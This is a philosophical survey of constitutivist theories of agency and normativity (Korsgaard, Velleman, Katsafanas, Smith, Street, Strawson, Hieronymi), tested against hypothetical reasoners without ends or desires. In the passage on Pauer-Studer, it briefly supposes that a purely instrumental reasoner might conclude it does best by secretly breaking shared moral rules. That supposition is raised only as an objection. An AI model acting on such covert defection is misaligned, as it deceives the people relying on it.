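### Animals as agents without the moral law

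Korsgaard holds that animals act, although her theory might seem to imply otherwise because they do not follow either of Kant's imperatives. According to Kohler's *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, she defines action as intelligent movement, which an animal guides by a representation of its surroundings. A bat that swerves after an insect is acting, but a plant that turns towards the light is not, because it does not represent anything.

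On this account, every action has an incentive and a principle. The incentive is a representation that already has some motivational force, such as a bat's perception of an insect as food. People choose their principles, while other animals' principles are instincts, which connect a perception to a response. Korsgaard thinks that if the perception moved the bat directly, the movement would belong to the perception and not to the bat. Instinct makes the movement the bat's own because the bat's instincts are part of its nature as a whole. The bat is therefore autonomous, but less so than a person, because laws of its own nature govern it but it has not chosen them.

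Animals can also learn, and one escaping from a predator may choose between hiding places. Korsgaard calls this ability intelligence. Reason is the further ability to assess the grounds of one's beliefs and actions, as when a frightened person asks whether her fear is a good reason to hide. A rabbit cannot ask what it should treat as a reason, so the categorical imperative has nothing to regulate, and the rabbit is not at fault for failing to test its maxims. It can still fail by a standard of its own, and not just in an observer's judgment. If it bolts into the open, its movement has not done what the rabbit's nature requires.

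Korsgaard accepts that the moral law does not bind some agents, but she does not think this leaves us free to treat them as we like. She argues that when we value ourselves, we value beings for whom things can be good or bad, and the other animals are such beings too. Kahn objects that someone could value her animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard replies that nobody could sincerely say this, because anyone who learned that she was about to lose her reason and then be tortured would think the torture mattered. Kahn doubts that everyone would agree. When he gives his students a similar case about losing all their memories, few say that they should be afraid.

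### Two ways to classify a merely instrumental reasoner

Korsgaard can use her account of animals to describe the merely instrumental reasoner in a new way. It may be an agent in the way a bat is, though much better at planning, rather than a non-agent or a rational agent that exercises its capacities badly. It is enormously intelligent, but it does not choose its ends and cannot ask whether they are worth having, so the moral law would not bind it. On this view, a being does not come any closer to having moral obligations by getting better at choosing means, however much it improves.

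Whether Korsgaard's argument applies to a planner depends on how we describe the planner. A planner often has to decide between ends, such as safety and speed, and it may ask which of them it has more reason to pursue. If it can ask this, it has the reflective distance from its desires that Korsgaard finds in people. It then needs a principle for choosing, and it will have one, such as always pursuing what it wants most strongly over its whole existence. That principle has the form of a law for all its choices, so the categorical imperative in Korsgaard's thin sense binds the planner, and the planner complies. The moral law binds it only if her arguments about humanity or public reasons succeed.

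The answering reasoner differs from both. It has reflective distance, because it can doubt a judgment about what Anna should do and look for better grounds. But it isn't efficacious in Korsgaard's sense, because it doesn't set out to bring anything about. Korsgaard argues that you must value your humanity, because otherwise you would have no reason to act and could not act at all. The answering reasoner can accept that consequence and go on answering questions. Its unity is that of a thinker, and Korsgaard says that somebody who rejected basic logical principles would have a jumble of unrelated beliefs and not a functioning mind. So on her view, logic binds the answering reasoner as firmly as it binds us.

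*The Sources of Normativity* gives some support to the opposite conclusion. Korsgaard says that imaginary alien scientists must have asked what they ought to believe and decided that the question was worth pursuing. She infers that they face normative problems like ours. If the answering reasoner takes up Anna's question because it judges the question worth answering, it has an end after all, and the argument about efficacy and autonomy applies to it. It is exempt from that argument only if it answers without ever having made such a choice.

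### The problem of bad action

A man who spends a year preparing to poison his business partner, and then does it, acts on a maxim that he could not will as a universal law. If following the categorical imperative is what makes someone an agent, he seems not to be one. The killing would then not be his action, although he deliberated at length about what to do. This conclusion is absurd, and it would also prevent us from holding him responsible.

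The usual reply, that an agent need only be subject to the standards of agency, helps Korsgaard less, because she holds that an agent makes herself an agent by conforming to them. She therefore appeals to degrees of conformity. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house if its parts hold together well enough. Similarly, bad actions unify their agent less well than good ones, and the poisoner is a defective agent. The earlier paper *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 1999) compares the unity of a person to that of a city with a constitution. It holds that an action is good because the person deliberates and chooses in a way that gives her this unity.

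Pauer-Studer objects that evil people often have well-organised plans and stand over and above their impulses as much as anyone does. The poisoner controlled his temper for a year, while a kind woman may constantly break her resolutions and forget whom she has promised to help. If unity consists in having coherent plans and keeping to them, the poisoner is more unified than she is. Korsgaard could reply that real unity requires willing maxims that everyone could share. But that would make it true by definition that wrongdoing divides a person, and it would not explain why the poisoner should care about this sort of unity when he already has the sort that his plans require.

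Evidence from less well-organised agents also makes the scale hard to use. In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, Berdini (2017) examines what the literature calls disorders of agency. She argues that people with these disorders are genuine agents and that Korsgaard's norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient to account for them. Berdini keeps the idea that agency comes in degrees, but she thinks it depends partly on our relations with other people and our practices of holding one another answerable. If agency has more than one dimension, a worse person is not necessarily less of an agent.

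Korsgaard also answers that a bad person may govern himself by the wrong law. In Plato's *Republic*, bad cities still have constitutions, and the corresponding kinds of people are ruled by honour, prudence, wantonness or obsession. The poisoner might have made the success of his business his law. This explains how he can be both bad and self-governing, but Pauer-Studer points out that it conflicts with Korsgaard's derivation of morality. If he can be autonomous under another law, autonomy does not commit an agent to the categorical imperative.

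Korsgaard's distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law removes the contradiction. The poisoner breaks the moral law but follows the categorical imperative in the thin sense, because his maxim is a law for his whole life. He is therefore fully an agent. But then following the moral law is not what makes someone an agent, so its authority over him must come from somewhere else.

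G. A. Cohen made a similar point with the example of an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso reflects, endorses his code and resists the temptation to break it. Korsgaard grants that the code gives him real obligations. She thinks he would give up the code if he reflected further on the value of his humanity, though she admits this depends on how far he reflects. Pauer-Studer replies that the authority of morality cannot depend on a criminal's willingness to reflect.

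Baiasu (2016), in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, finds a related difficulty in Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity. If every action requires a commitment to this value, wrong actions require it too, so the commitment cannot guide our choice of actions. If only fully rational action requires the commitment, it can guide us, but then it is hard to claim that people necessarily act this way, since many plainly do not.

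### Constitutive and regulative rules

Pauer-Studer's own solution relies on a distinction between constitutive and regulative rules. Constitutive rules make up a practice, while regulative rules guide people who already take part in it. A chess player who moves a pawn sideways once has made a mistake, and her opponent will correct her. If she keeps doing it and rejects the rule, she is no longer playing chess.

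She applies this distinction to Kant's different statements of the categorical imperative. The tests of whether everyone could act on our maxim, and whether we are using someone merely as a means, are regulative rules. The constitutive principle is that we must act as members of a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who live under common laws. Someone who lies to avoid an awkward conversation breaks a regulative rule but remains a moral agent. If he rejected the idea of common laws altogether, he might lose his moral identity, but he would still be an agent. The poisoner is therefore no problem for the theory of agency, however bad he is.

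This removes the absurdity, because Pauer-Studer no longer derives the moral law from agency. She treats the moral law as constitutive of morality and argues separately for taking part in morality. She argues that we can all affect one another, and that without principles that secure mutual respect, each of us would be subject to other people's arbitrary wills. She thinks no reasonable practical point of view could justify rejecting such principles. But she denies that every agent is inescapably committed to morality, and sees this as an advantage because it leaves room for people who refuse the commitment.

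The comparison with chess is least helpful for people who give up morality. Someone who gives up chess is free of its rules, but the Mafioso is still supposed to be at fault. Pauer-Studer agrees that the moral law remains valid for him, but the distinction between kinds of rules cannot explain why. The explanation has to come from his reasons for joining the moral community.

Those reasons may not extend to every deliberator. An answering reasoner has no ends that other people could frustrate, so it has nothing to protect by joining. A merely instrumental reasoner does have ends, and if it is vulnerable it will see the point of rules that restrain others. But it may also see that it would do best to break them in secret. Pauer-Studer says the reason she has in mind goes beyond instrumental reasoning, so she needs to show that a being that recognises only instrumental reasons also has this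 one.

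## 1989 to 2015: Velleman, Katsafanas, Smith and Street on what makes an agent

Korsgaard builds a principle of willing universally into agency. The constitutivists David Velleman, Paul Katsafanas and Michael Smith each start instead from a feature of agency with no moral content and see how much morality follows from it. They reach very different results. Sharon Street starts from valuing and concludes that no particular morality follows.

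A variant of the answering reasoner shows how their theories differ. Someone asks it whether Anna should sell her house. It knows its own workings well enough to predict, before it has finished weighing her reasons, that it will say yes, and it does. Like the original, it has no ends, so it does not want to be right about itself. It has a kind of self-knowledge that Velleman thinks is central to agency, but lacks the desires that Smith's account requires.

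### Velleman on full action and purposive activity

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) holds that a movement can have a goal without being a full action. Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out to catch it. We can explain the movement by your desire to save the glass and your belief about how to do so, but Velleman doesn't count it as a full action, because it happens before you have a chance to direct it. If an older child holds up the glass and dares you to catch it, you can make the same movement as a full action.

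The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that draw a similar contrast, between full-fledged action and "mere activity". Velleman's distinctive claim is that the reflex lacks an aim that all full actions share, whatever their other goals. *Practical Reflection* (1989) describes this aim as understanding what one is doing, the 1996 paper as consciously controlling one's behaviour, and *How We Get Along* (2009) as doing what makes sense. These descriptions are compatible because Velleman thinks we control our behaviour through our understanding of it.

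Velleman argues that practical reasoning must have an aim because people can succeed or fail at it. Saying that the aim is to work out what to do doesn't specify it, just as telling a hunter only to find "the quarry" doesn't tell him what to look for. He also rejects the traditional answer that every action aims at the good. If "good" just means whatever an action aims at, the answer is uninformative. If it means something with value of its own, the answer implies that people who knowingly pursue bad ends, like Satan in *Paradise Lost*, are not acting.

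Velleman models his account of agency on belief. Believing a claim, assuming it for the sake of argument and imagining it all involve regarding it as true in some way, but only a believer does so with the aim of getting the truth right. She need not care about this aim, because it may belong to her cognitive faculties rather than to her. But someone with no inclination to accept what seems true about a topic has no beliefs about it, rather than irrational ones, so evidence gives her no reason to believe anything about it.

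Velleman thinks reasons for action work in the same way. They depend on an inclination that all agents have, so they do not vary with personal taste. A being without that inclination is not irrational, because it is not in a position to act. When Enoch later asked why anyone should care about being an agent, Velleman replied that only an agent can ask that question.

When you catch the glass on purpose, the inclination first holds you back until you have accepted that you are going to reach out. It then gives you an additional motive to reach out, because you now expect to. You know what you are doing because your own thought brought the action about. Velleman calls this knowledge *directive*. Knowledge is *receptive* when it responds to facts that already hold, as when you notice that your hand has moved. Controlling your movement is something you do, but it can't be a further full action,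 because you would then have to control the controlling, and so on without end.

On this account, reasons are considerations that bear on the aim. *How We Get Along* compares an agent to an improvising actor who tries to stay in character. Hazlett (2009), reviewing the book, notes that most of its views are not new and that the comparison unifies them. Velleman, replying to critics, describes a person who sees what there is to cry about and has a cry for that reason. She is like a method actor who really feels the emotion and improvises the part, except that her situation is real. In the chapter *Meaning*, he says that an agent tries to act in ways that others could explain by her motives, habits and other characteristics.

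A person can satisfy this norm without acting morally. A cruel joke makes sense coming from a cruel man, and a consistent villain may be very easy to understand. Velleman calls practical reasoning "pro-moral", but he does not think it requires people to act morally. People who deal with one another need to understand one another, which gives them some reason to develop shared ways of behaving.

### Setiya's objection and a reply

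Kieran Setiya denies that intentional action requires any such aim. In *Explaining Action* (2003) and *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he agrees that people who act intentionally have beliefs about what they are doing and why, but he thinks such beliefs can move them without a desire to understand themselves. A woman who crosses the road to buy bread believes she is crossing it for that purpose, and this belief helps to guide her. It is hard to see why she must also want her behaviour to make sense. If she need not want this, acting intentionally does not subject her to a norm of self-understanding. Setiya concludes that agency alone is not enough to support the standards of practical reason.

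Velleman's 1996 paper already suggests a reply. He asks what agency is, without claiming to capture everything people ordinarily call an action, and he thinks a capacity's nature is revealed only when someone exercises it fully. The woman's walk could therefore be an imperfect kind of action. He can also deny that she lacks the aim, since it may belong to her psychological mechanisms without her noticing it. In *Practical Reflection* he describes walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly being unable to say what you are doing there, and stopping.

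But someone who has forgotten her errand no longer knows which way to go, so she would stop even if she had no interest in understanding herself. The appeal to full agency also limits Velleman's conclusion, because if some intentional actions lack the aim of self-understanding, a merely instrumental reasoner that never has this aim can plan and carry out a robbery without being subject to his norm. The norm would then not bind every being that the standard conception counts as an agent.

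### Katsafanas on activity and resistance

Katsafanas asks why action should have a constitutive aim, as chess does, when it has no rulebook. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), he looks for the aim in the psychology of reflective action, action that someone chooses after considering what to do. Drawing on Friedrich Nietzsche, he argues that such action has two constitutive aims.

Katsafanas calls one of these aims agential activity. A person who deliberates is trying to settle by her own choice what she will do, but her motives can influence the deliberation itself. Suppose a man refuses to recommend a colleague and thinks he is being fair, but envy has made every flaw in her work stand out to him. Katsafanas counts him as active in producing the action if he would still approve of refusing after learning about the envy, and as not fully active otherwise. As a deliberator,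 he aims at approval that would survive learning his motives, so he has reason to avoid actions that he can approve of only while he misunderstands them.

The other aim is what Nietzsche called the will to power. Katsafanas takes this to mean the aim of meeting and overcoming resistance, which need not involve dominating anybody. He thinks drives motivate human action, and that a drive seeks its own exercise as well as particular objects. Someone who loves crosswords isn't satisfied with a completed grid, because she wants to solve the puzzle, and solving it involves overcoming resistance. If all human actions come from drives, everyone has this aim. Walden summarises the resulting norm as a requirement to structure our activities so that we are constantly overcoming challenges.

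Taking a lift or lying down for a nap does not look like a search for resistance. Katsafanas can reply that other reasons may outweigh the reason to seek challenges, and that rest often prepares us for something harder. But the first reply assumes that a person taking a nap has the aim of seeking challenges, and it is unclear why they must. The norm of seeking challenges also leaves most of morality open, because a burglar can follow it by picking difficult locks. Katsafanas uses it mainly to assess values that people already hold. Valuing the avoidance of all difficulty, for example, would conflict with an aim we cannot give up.

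A rational being without drives would not have the will to power. Katsafanas's argument is about human action, so this is not an objection to it. But if he is right, the norm holds for all humans because of the kind of agents they are, and it might not hold for a different kind of agent.

### Smith on good agents and ideal ones

Smith tries to derive a good deal of morality from a much simpler account of action. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, begins with the "standard story", which comes from David Hume and Davidson. On this story, a bodily movement is an action if it results in the right way from a final desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake, and a belief about how to realise that desire. An agent is a being with the capacity to realise its final desires, given its beliefs.

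Smith adds that agents are what Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a "goodness-fixing kind", meaning that what an agent is determines what makes an agent good. The same is true of knives but not of pebbles. A good agent has, and exercises to a high degree, the capacity to know the world and to realise its final desires in it.

So far this standard excludes very little. Smith imagines a man who tortures a baby for fun and whose only final desire is to have fun. The man may know exactly what he is doing and be good at getting what he wants. To show that he still has a reason to stop, Smith asks what the man would want if both capacities were at their best. Smith holds that whatever this ideal counterpart would desire for its own sake is good relative to the man, and that the man has reason to desire it too.

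The argument about ideal agents has six steps:

1. An ideal agent fully exercises both capacities, and would do so in a wide range of possible circumstances.
2. Suppose she has a final desire to believe that her brother is innocent. To be sure of realising it, she must believe this whether or not it is true. But to know the world, she must be sensitive to whether it is true. She cannot do both.
3. A stronger desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge would remove the conflict. Since an ideal agent's psychology is as coherent as possible, she has this desire.
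4. Similar reasoning applies to her later capacities and to her capacity to realise her desires. She therefore also wants to make sure, as far as she can, that she goes on having both capacities.
5. It would be arbitrary to care only about her own capacities. She can't directly control her own later beliefs and desires, just as she cannot directly control other people's.
6. Every ideal agent therefore has a dominant desire to help and not to interfere with anyone whose capacities depend on what she does.

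If the argument works, every actual agent, including the torturer, has reason to help and not to interfere. Smith uses this result to explain more familiar duties. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema, and then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, gives her a false belief and takes away her chance to do something else that evening. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and strangers untrustworthy damages her capacity to know the world.

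Hume's defenders can resist the third step by assessing knowledge and the satisfaction of desire separately, so that doing better at one sometimes means doing worse at the other. Smith replies that we should accept such a divided ideal only if there is no more unified one. Hume's defenders might also say that the conflict would not arise for an agent who never had a desire to believe something whether or not it was true. But Smith requires an ideal agent's capacities to be robust, so they must also work in circumstances where the agent does have such a desire.

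The fifth step is harder to defend. A woman may care about her later self because that self will carry on her projects, and a stranger will not. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, reports another of Smith's arguments, that an agent has to rely on others not to interfere with her, and it would be arbitrary not to extend the same concern to them. But relying on others gives her a reason to want them not to interfere, and this becomes a reason for her not to interfere with them only if her restraint affects theirs, or if her interests and theirs already count equally. Korsgaard found a similar gap in Gewirth's argument.

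Davis asks what the argument would require of us if it succeeded. Stopping a friend from taking a drug that will damage her reasoning interferes with her present choice, but letting her take it fails to protect her later capacities. Davis argues that we must never interfere but need only sometimes help.

In *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) thinks the leading constitutivist theories rest on implausible assumptions about agency, though he keeps Smith's strategy of appealing to ideal agents. He argues that we have reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents in satisfying our various desires. This claim may be easier to derive from the standard story, but it does not obviously protect a baby, who cannot yet cooperate.

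Smith's theory allows for bad action. The torturer has the capacities that make someone an agent, so he is an agent who falls short of the ideal. The same is true of a merely instrumental reasoner, which has reason to help and not to interfere even if it has never considered the matter. Smith holds people responsible only if they could have recognised and responded to the arguments, so he does not infer that all such beings are to blame.

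### Street on the standpoint of valuing

Street denies that such arguments can establish moral norms. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), she holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. Valuing is therefore the constitutive feature in her theory, and it involves taking some things to count in favour of others.

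Suppose a woman says she has decisive reason to be at her sister's wedding tonight, but denies that she has any reason to catch the six o'clock train, while fully aware that only that train will get her there. On Street's view, this casts doubt on whether she really takes herself to have decisive reason to be at the wedding. Valuing an end in this way includes being committed to the necessary means, so everyone who values anything is subject to an instrumental norm.

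Street thinks that being a valuer does not in itself commit anyone to particular values. She calls this position Humean constructivism, and contrasts it with the Kantian view that moral requirements follow from the standpoint of any valuer. She imagines a perfectly coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer, and accepts that he has reason to torture people. The people around him still have good reason to stop him, because their reasons follow from their own values. Caligula is much like Smith's torturer, but Smith thinks an ideal version of such a man would want to help.

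On Street's account, a being that values nothing has no reasons. It is not at fault for valuing nothing, because it could have a reason to value something only if it already valued something else. Street thinks humans are in a similar position when they try to step back from all their values at once and ask which to adopt, because they would have no standard for choosing.

Southwood (2018) rejects Street's definition of constructivism in terms of a standpoint, and suggests that the role of certain standards of correct reasoning is central instead. An answering reasoner can meet standards of correct reasoning without having a standpoint in Street's sense, because it can reason correctly about Anna's values without sharing them or having any of its own.

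### The reasoner that predicts its own answers

The four theories can all be right about what is constitutive of action only if it has several constitutive features. Elijah Millgram suspects it has none. Walden reports that Millgram compares action to Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble one another without sharing any single feature. If action is like this, no norms follow from its nature, even if nobody can avoid acting. Walden replies that the failure of the proposals so far is weak evidence that action has no constitutive feature, since someone may still find a better proposal. Each theory yields a separate verdict on the answering reasoner that predicts its own answers.

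On Street's view, whether the being has reasons depends on whether it values anything. Its judgment that Anna has good reason to sell her house doesn't show that it values anything, because it can work out what follows from her values without sharing them, much as an atheist can work out what a religion forbids. If it values nothing, it has no reason to answer truthfully, or to answer at all, even if it predicts its own behaviour accurately. But if it took accuracy to count in favour of an answer, it would value something, and so would have reason to check its evidence.

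Katsafanas's theory also excludes the answering reasoner, because it has no drives. It may have to work hard on a difficult question, but it doesn't look for difficulty. Its confidence in its answers survives full knowledge of what produces them, and in this respect it resembles his active agent. But his theory requires that a person's approval of her action survive this knowledge, and the answering reasoner approves only of its reasoning.

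Velleman's theory is harder to apply, because a being without ends may still have his constitutive aim. Velleman uses "end" to mean something that an agent sees as a possible object of her actions. The constitutive aim is what makes someone an agent, so it has to come before her ends and cannot be one of them. He also accepts that we can consciously direct behaviour that has no goal. If an old friend walks into your office without warning, you may smile before you know it, but if you see him coming you can take control of the smile. Questions might prompt this reasoner's answers much as surprise prompts the smile, and it might then take control of them. On this view, it could be an agent without having any ends.

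Its accurate predictions do not show that it is one. It may simply observe how it works and foresee its answer as an astronomer foresees an eclipse, in which case its self-knowledge is receptive. We could test this by giving it a false prediction, so that it expects to say no while its reasoning is leading to yes. If it says yes and corrects the prediction, it was only observing itself. If expecting to say no inclines it to say no, it has something like the inclination Velleman describes. But then it is a worse adviser, because a belief about itself is affecting its verdict on Anna's house. Velleman could avoid this result by supposing that the inclination controls only whether and when it speaks, and that the evidence determines the verdict. In either case the norm requires only that its answers make sense coming from it, and a habitual liar's lies would meet that requirement.

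Smith has to decide whether the answering reasoner is a defective agent, as a toaster with a broken heating element is a defective toaster, or not an agent at all, as a bread bin is not a toaster. Since Smith says that someone is an agent in virtue of being *capable* of action, the reasoner's current lack of desires does not settle the question. Perhaps the reasoner would try to satisfy a desire if it acquired one. It would then be an agent that has never acted, because no desire has produced any of its answers. It would also be a defective agent, because its ideal counterpart would want to help Anna and the reasoner does not.

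Alternatively, it might be unable to have desires, or unable to turn them into behaviour. Smith would then have to say that it is not an agent, however much it knows about the world and itself, because it could not do anything with its knowledge.

Even if the being is a defective agent, it may not be at fault. It could follow all six steps of Smith's argument and explain to Anna why she has reason to help her neighbours. If understanding the argument could also make it want to help, then by remaining indifferent it would be failing to use a capacity it has, and Smith would hold it responsible. If no argument could give it a desire, it would still have a reason to help, but it would have an excuse for not doing so.

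## 1994 onwards: Strawson's Weather Watchers, and whether thinking is already acting

On Smith's theory, a being that could never turn a desire into behaviour would not be an agent, however much it knew. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson describes a race of such beings, the Weather Watchers. They are intelligent, rooted to the surface of their planet, and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and emotions, and they hope for sun and dread storms. But they lack the physiology that behaviour requires and are not even disposed to behave, so one that longs for rain does not lean towards the clouds or groan when they pass.

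Strawson was arguing against what he calls neobehaviourism, not constitutivism. Behaviourists had tried to define mental states in terms of behaviour, and he thinks many philosophers who rejected their definitions still assumed that a desire must at least dispose its owner to act. If Weather Watchers are possible, this assumption is false, because they have desires but are not disposed to do anything.

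The Weather Watchers are a harder case for constitutivists than an answering reasoner, which has beliefs but no desires, because events such as a drought can be bad for a Weather Watcher, while nothing goes well or badly for the reasoner. If hoping for rain involves taking something to count in its favour, a Weather Watcher values something in Street's sense. It might then have reason to welcome signs of rain, although it could never have reason to do anything about the weather.

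### Desires without dispositions to act

An obvious objection is that these creatures have no desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory of desire, on which to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. In its simplest form, the theory implies that a woman with a tendency to stutter wants to stutter. On a better version, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A Weather Watcher has no such disposition, so on this theory it does not want rain.

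The theory also has trouble with some human desires. Someone might want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, and no action could bring these things about. A defender can say that these are wishes and not desires, and could then say that the Weather Watchers only wish for rain.

In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) argues that this reply does not work in general. Suppose a man's closest friend has spent years on a theory about the chemistry of a distant planet. The man has no interest in the planet, but he badly wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the theory, he also wants the planet to be as it describes. He can do nothing about it, and he need not feel frustrated or spend his evenings gazing at the sky. His desire is still hard to dismiss as an idle wish, because it comes from concern for his friend, which gives it what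 Milligan calls a borrowed seriousness.

The objector can also say that a Weather Watcher is disposed to act, because it would try to bring rain if it had limbs and knew how to use them. According to Milligan, Strawson answers by limiting what can trigger a disposition. Putting salt in water triggers its disposition to dissolve, but turning a thing into an agent cannot be part of what triggers a disposition. Milligan gives the example of his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone first organised it into a person like him, but the heap has no such disposition.

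Strawson's limit separates the Weather Watchers from people who are paralysed. Milligan says a paralysed person is still an agent, and is frustrated partly because she has dispositions that do not lead to action. She can intend to raise her arm and fail to raise it. A Weather Watcher has no means of trying and no disposition to try, so it is not an agent whose body fails to carry out its intentions.

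Milligan's second limit is that the triggering conditions for a particular action cannot include new beliefs about what is desirable or which actions would work. Otherwise Gandhi would have had a disposition to murder, since he would have murdered people if he had come to think it desirable and had the chance. Someone who would act only after such a change has at most a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan notes that Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, treats this distinction as a quibble. Milligan replies that we rely on it when we judge character, because we blame a person for a murderous disposition she has now, but at worst call her weak if she could acquire one.

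The case of Gandhi supports the part of this limit that concerns what is desirable. The part about means is less convincing. A woman who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination is already disposed to do whatever she believes will open it. That disposition is not yet tied to any particular number, but it is all that the better version of the action-based theory requires. Milligan's limit is therefore only a small problem for that theory. The Weather Watchers are a more serious counterexample because they lack even the general disposition.

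### What wanting is, if it is not a disposition to act

If the Weather Watchers have desires, something other than a tendency to act must make those states desires. Strawson thinks it is a connection with pleasure and displeasure. A Weather Watcher wants sun because it would be pleased if the sun came out and displeased if it did not.

In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers refute the action-based theory, but he thinks the same method refutes Strawson's own theory. Strawson warns against generalising from humans, in whom wanting usually goes with acting. Human wanting usually goes with feeling too, so Roughley imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, which have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they feel nothing either way. He suggests that wanting is an attitude one could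 express by saying "Let it be the case that it rains", and that action and pleasure are only its typical effects.

Roughley supports this with ordinary examples. A man who jogs before breakfast for his health wants to jog, though he may expect no pleasure from it. Cleaners who say they want to empty the bin in your office are not looking forward to it. But the jogger and the cleaners do act on what they want. Without action or feeling, it is less clear that "Let it rain" expresses a want rather than just a way of sorting days into two groups. Roughley allows that we might not call what remains "wanting" in the everyday sense.

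He also argues that nothing could want without believing, since wanting something to be the case requires an idea of things being the case. But he thinks a being could arguably have beliefs without any desires, as the answering reasoner is supposed to.

### The case that thinking is acting

When Strawson says the Weather Watchers cannot act, he means that they are incapable of overt behaviour. Milligan points out that mental arithmetic involves a different kind of action. If a Weather Watcher can do a sum on purpose, it acts intentionally and is therefore an agent in the standard sense, even though nobody could observe it acting.

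Suppose a Weather Watcher wants to know whether it will rain before dark. It turns its attention to the western sky, because storms usually come from there. It decides to consider the wind before the temperature, tries to remember what happened the last time the clouds looked like this, rechecks a step that seems doubtful, and stops when it is confident enough. It does each of these things for a reason and could have done otherwise, which is what we look for in deciding whether a person's movement is an intentional action. Ferrero similarly regards practical reflection as an exercise of full intentional agency.

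If this is right, nothing can deliberate in this way without being an agent, and the pure thinker is an agent whose actions are all mental. The hypothetical imperative then applies to it. A thinker that has set out to learn whether it will rain, and knows that it must consider the wind to do so, is at fault if it neither considers the wind nor gives up the inquiry. Kant's categorical imperative would also govern its maxims of inquiry. But its actions would affect only its own thoughts, so it would have very few moral duties.

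On Smith's theory, a Weather Watcher would be an agent only with respect to its curiosity. If it wants to know whether it will rain, it can realise that desire by thinking, but it can do nothing to realise its desire for rain.

### Strawson's case that most thinking happens to us

In "Mental Ballistics" (2003), Strawson argues that very little of our thinking is action. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson recognises only two kinds of mental action: volition and catalysis, the mental preparation for receiving thoughts. You can put a question to yourself, or bring your attention back when it wanders, but then you have to wait for something to come. Strawson's main argument is that people do not intentionally control the results of their thinking, including judgments, decisions and creative ideas, so these results are not actions.

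If someone asks you to name a river in Africa, you may think of the Nile. You don't choose to think of it, because you would already have to be thinking of it to make that choice. Even if you run through several rivers and choose one, each must first have occurred to you without your choosing it. A Weather Watcher likewise cannot first intend to judge that it will rain and then carry out the intention, at least in ordinary reasoning, because it does not yet know what it will conclude.

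The argument shows that reaching a particular conclusion is not normally something we do intentionally, but the reasoning that leads to it could still be an action. A man looking for his keys cannot make them be in the drawer, but he looks there on purpose. Strawson can accept this and say that the looking corresponds to catalysis. The disagreement is then about how much of thinking resembles looking. A person doing long division follows a learned procedure and keeps track of her place, so she seems to be active throughout, even if each digit simply comes to her. But when a solution occurs to her in the bath, she may have done nothing towards it for hours.

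Strawson's view has different consequences for the pure thinker depending on how its thinking begins. If it puts questions to itself, it performs at least a few mental actions, so it is an agent in the standard sense, though barely. But a Weather Watcher might never do this. Seeing a cloud might make it wonder about rain, which might remind it of last year's storms and lead it to judge that rain is coming, without the creature directing any of these steps. Its thoughts could still follow from one another for good reasons, and new evidence could still change its mind, so by every ordinary test it would be reasoning. If this were a mere succession of thoughts because nobody set it going, a good deal of human reasoning would be too.

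Strawson's view therefore allows a being to deliberate without being an agent. The constitutivist cannot show that the norms of action bind such a being by pointing out that it thinks. But if its beliefs simply happen to it, it may seem that nothing could be its fault either.

### Settling a question and managing one's mind

Pamela Hieronymi's *Two Kinds of Agency* (2009) offers a possible solution to this difficulty by distinguishing two ways we can control our own minds, only one of which is ordinary intentional action.

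Suppose a woman looks at the cracks in a bridge and concludes that it is unsafe. She forms this belief by settling the question of whether the bridge is safe, not by deciding to have the belief and then producing it. Because the belief embodies her answer to that question, other people can ask her why she thinks so, and she is open to criticism if her reasons are bad. Hieronymi calls this kind of control over one's beliefs evaluative control.

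If the same woman also wants to stop worrying about the bridge, she can drink some tea, read a novel or drive home by another road. She can manage her mind in this way, much as she might tidy a room, for any reason that makes it seem worth doing. Settling a question is not voluntary in this sense. If someone offers her a thousand pounds to believe that the bridge is safe, the offer gives her a reason to try to acquire the belief, perhaps by hypnosis, but it has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe.

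On this view, Strawson is right that a conclusion is not normally an intentional action, but it does not follow that the conclusion merely happens to the thinker, as a headache does. A pure thinker can settle questions without ever managing its mind. It would not be an agent in the standard sense, but it would still be answerable for its beliefs. If a Weather Watcher concludes from a single red sunset that it will never rain again, we can say that it has judged badly, not only that it has malfunctioned.

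Hieronymi also thinks that a person who forms an intention settles the question of whether to do something. An answering reasoner never settles such a question for itself, so it is answerable for its belief about Anna's house but has no intention to answer for. A being can therefore be answerable for its answers without being subject to the norms for intentions.

### Constitutivism about belief

If a being can be answerable without being an agent, there should be norms for it to answer to. Constitutivists about belief try to derive these norms from what a belief is. O'Neill instead extends the categorical imperative to thinking.

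Flowerree, in *Epistemic Schmagency?*, states the central claim as a standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Velleman first located this standard in the activity of believing, which he said aims at truth. Nishi Shah objected that wishful thinking does not aim at truth, yet we still count a wishful thought as a belief, though a faulty one. In a joint 2005 paper, Shah and Velleman located the standard in the concept of belief instead, so that a belief that ignores the evidence is still a belief and is subject to the standard it fails to meet.

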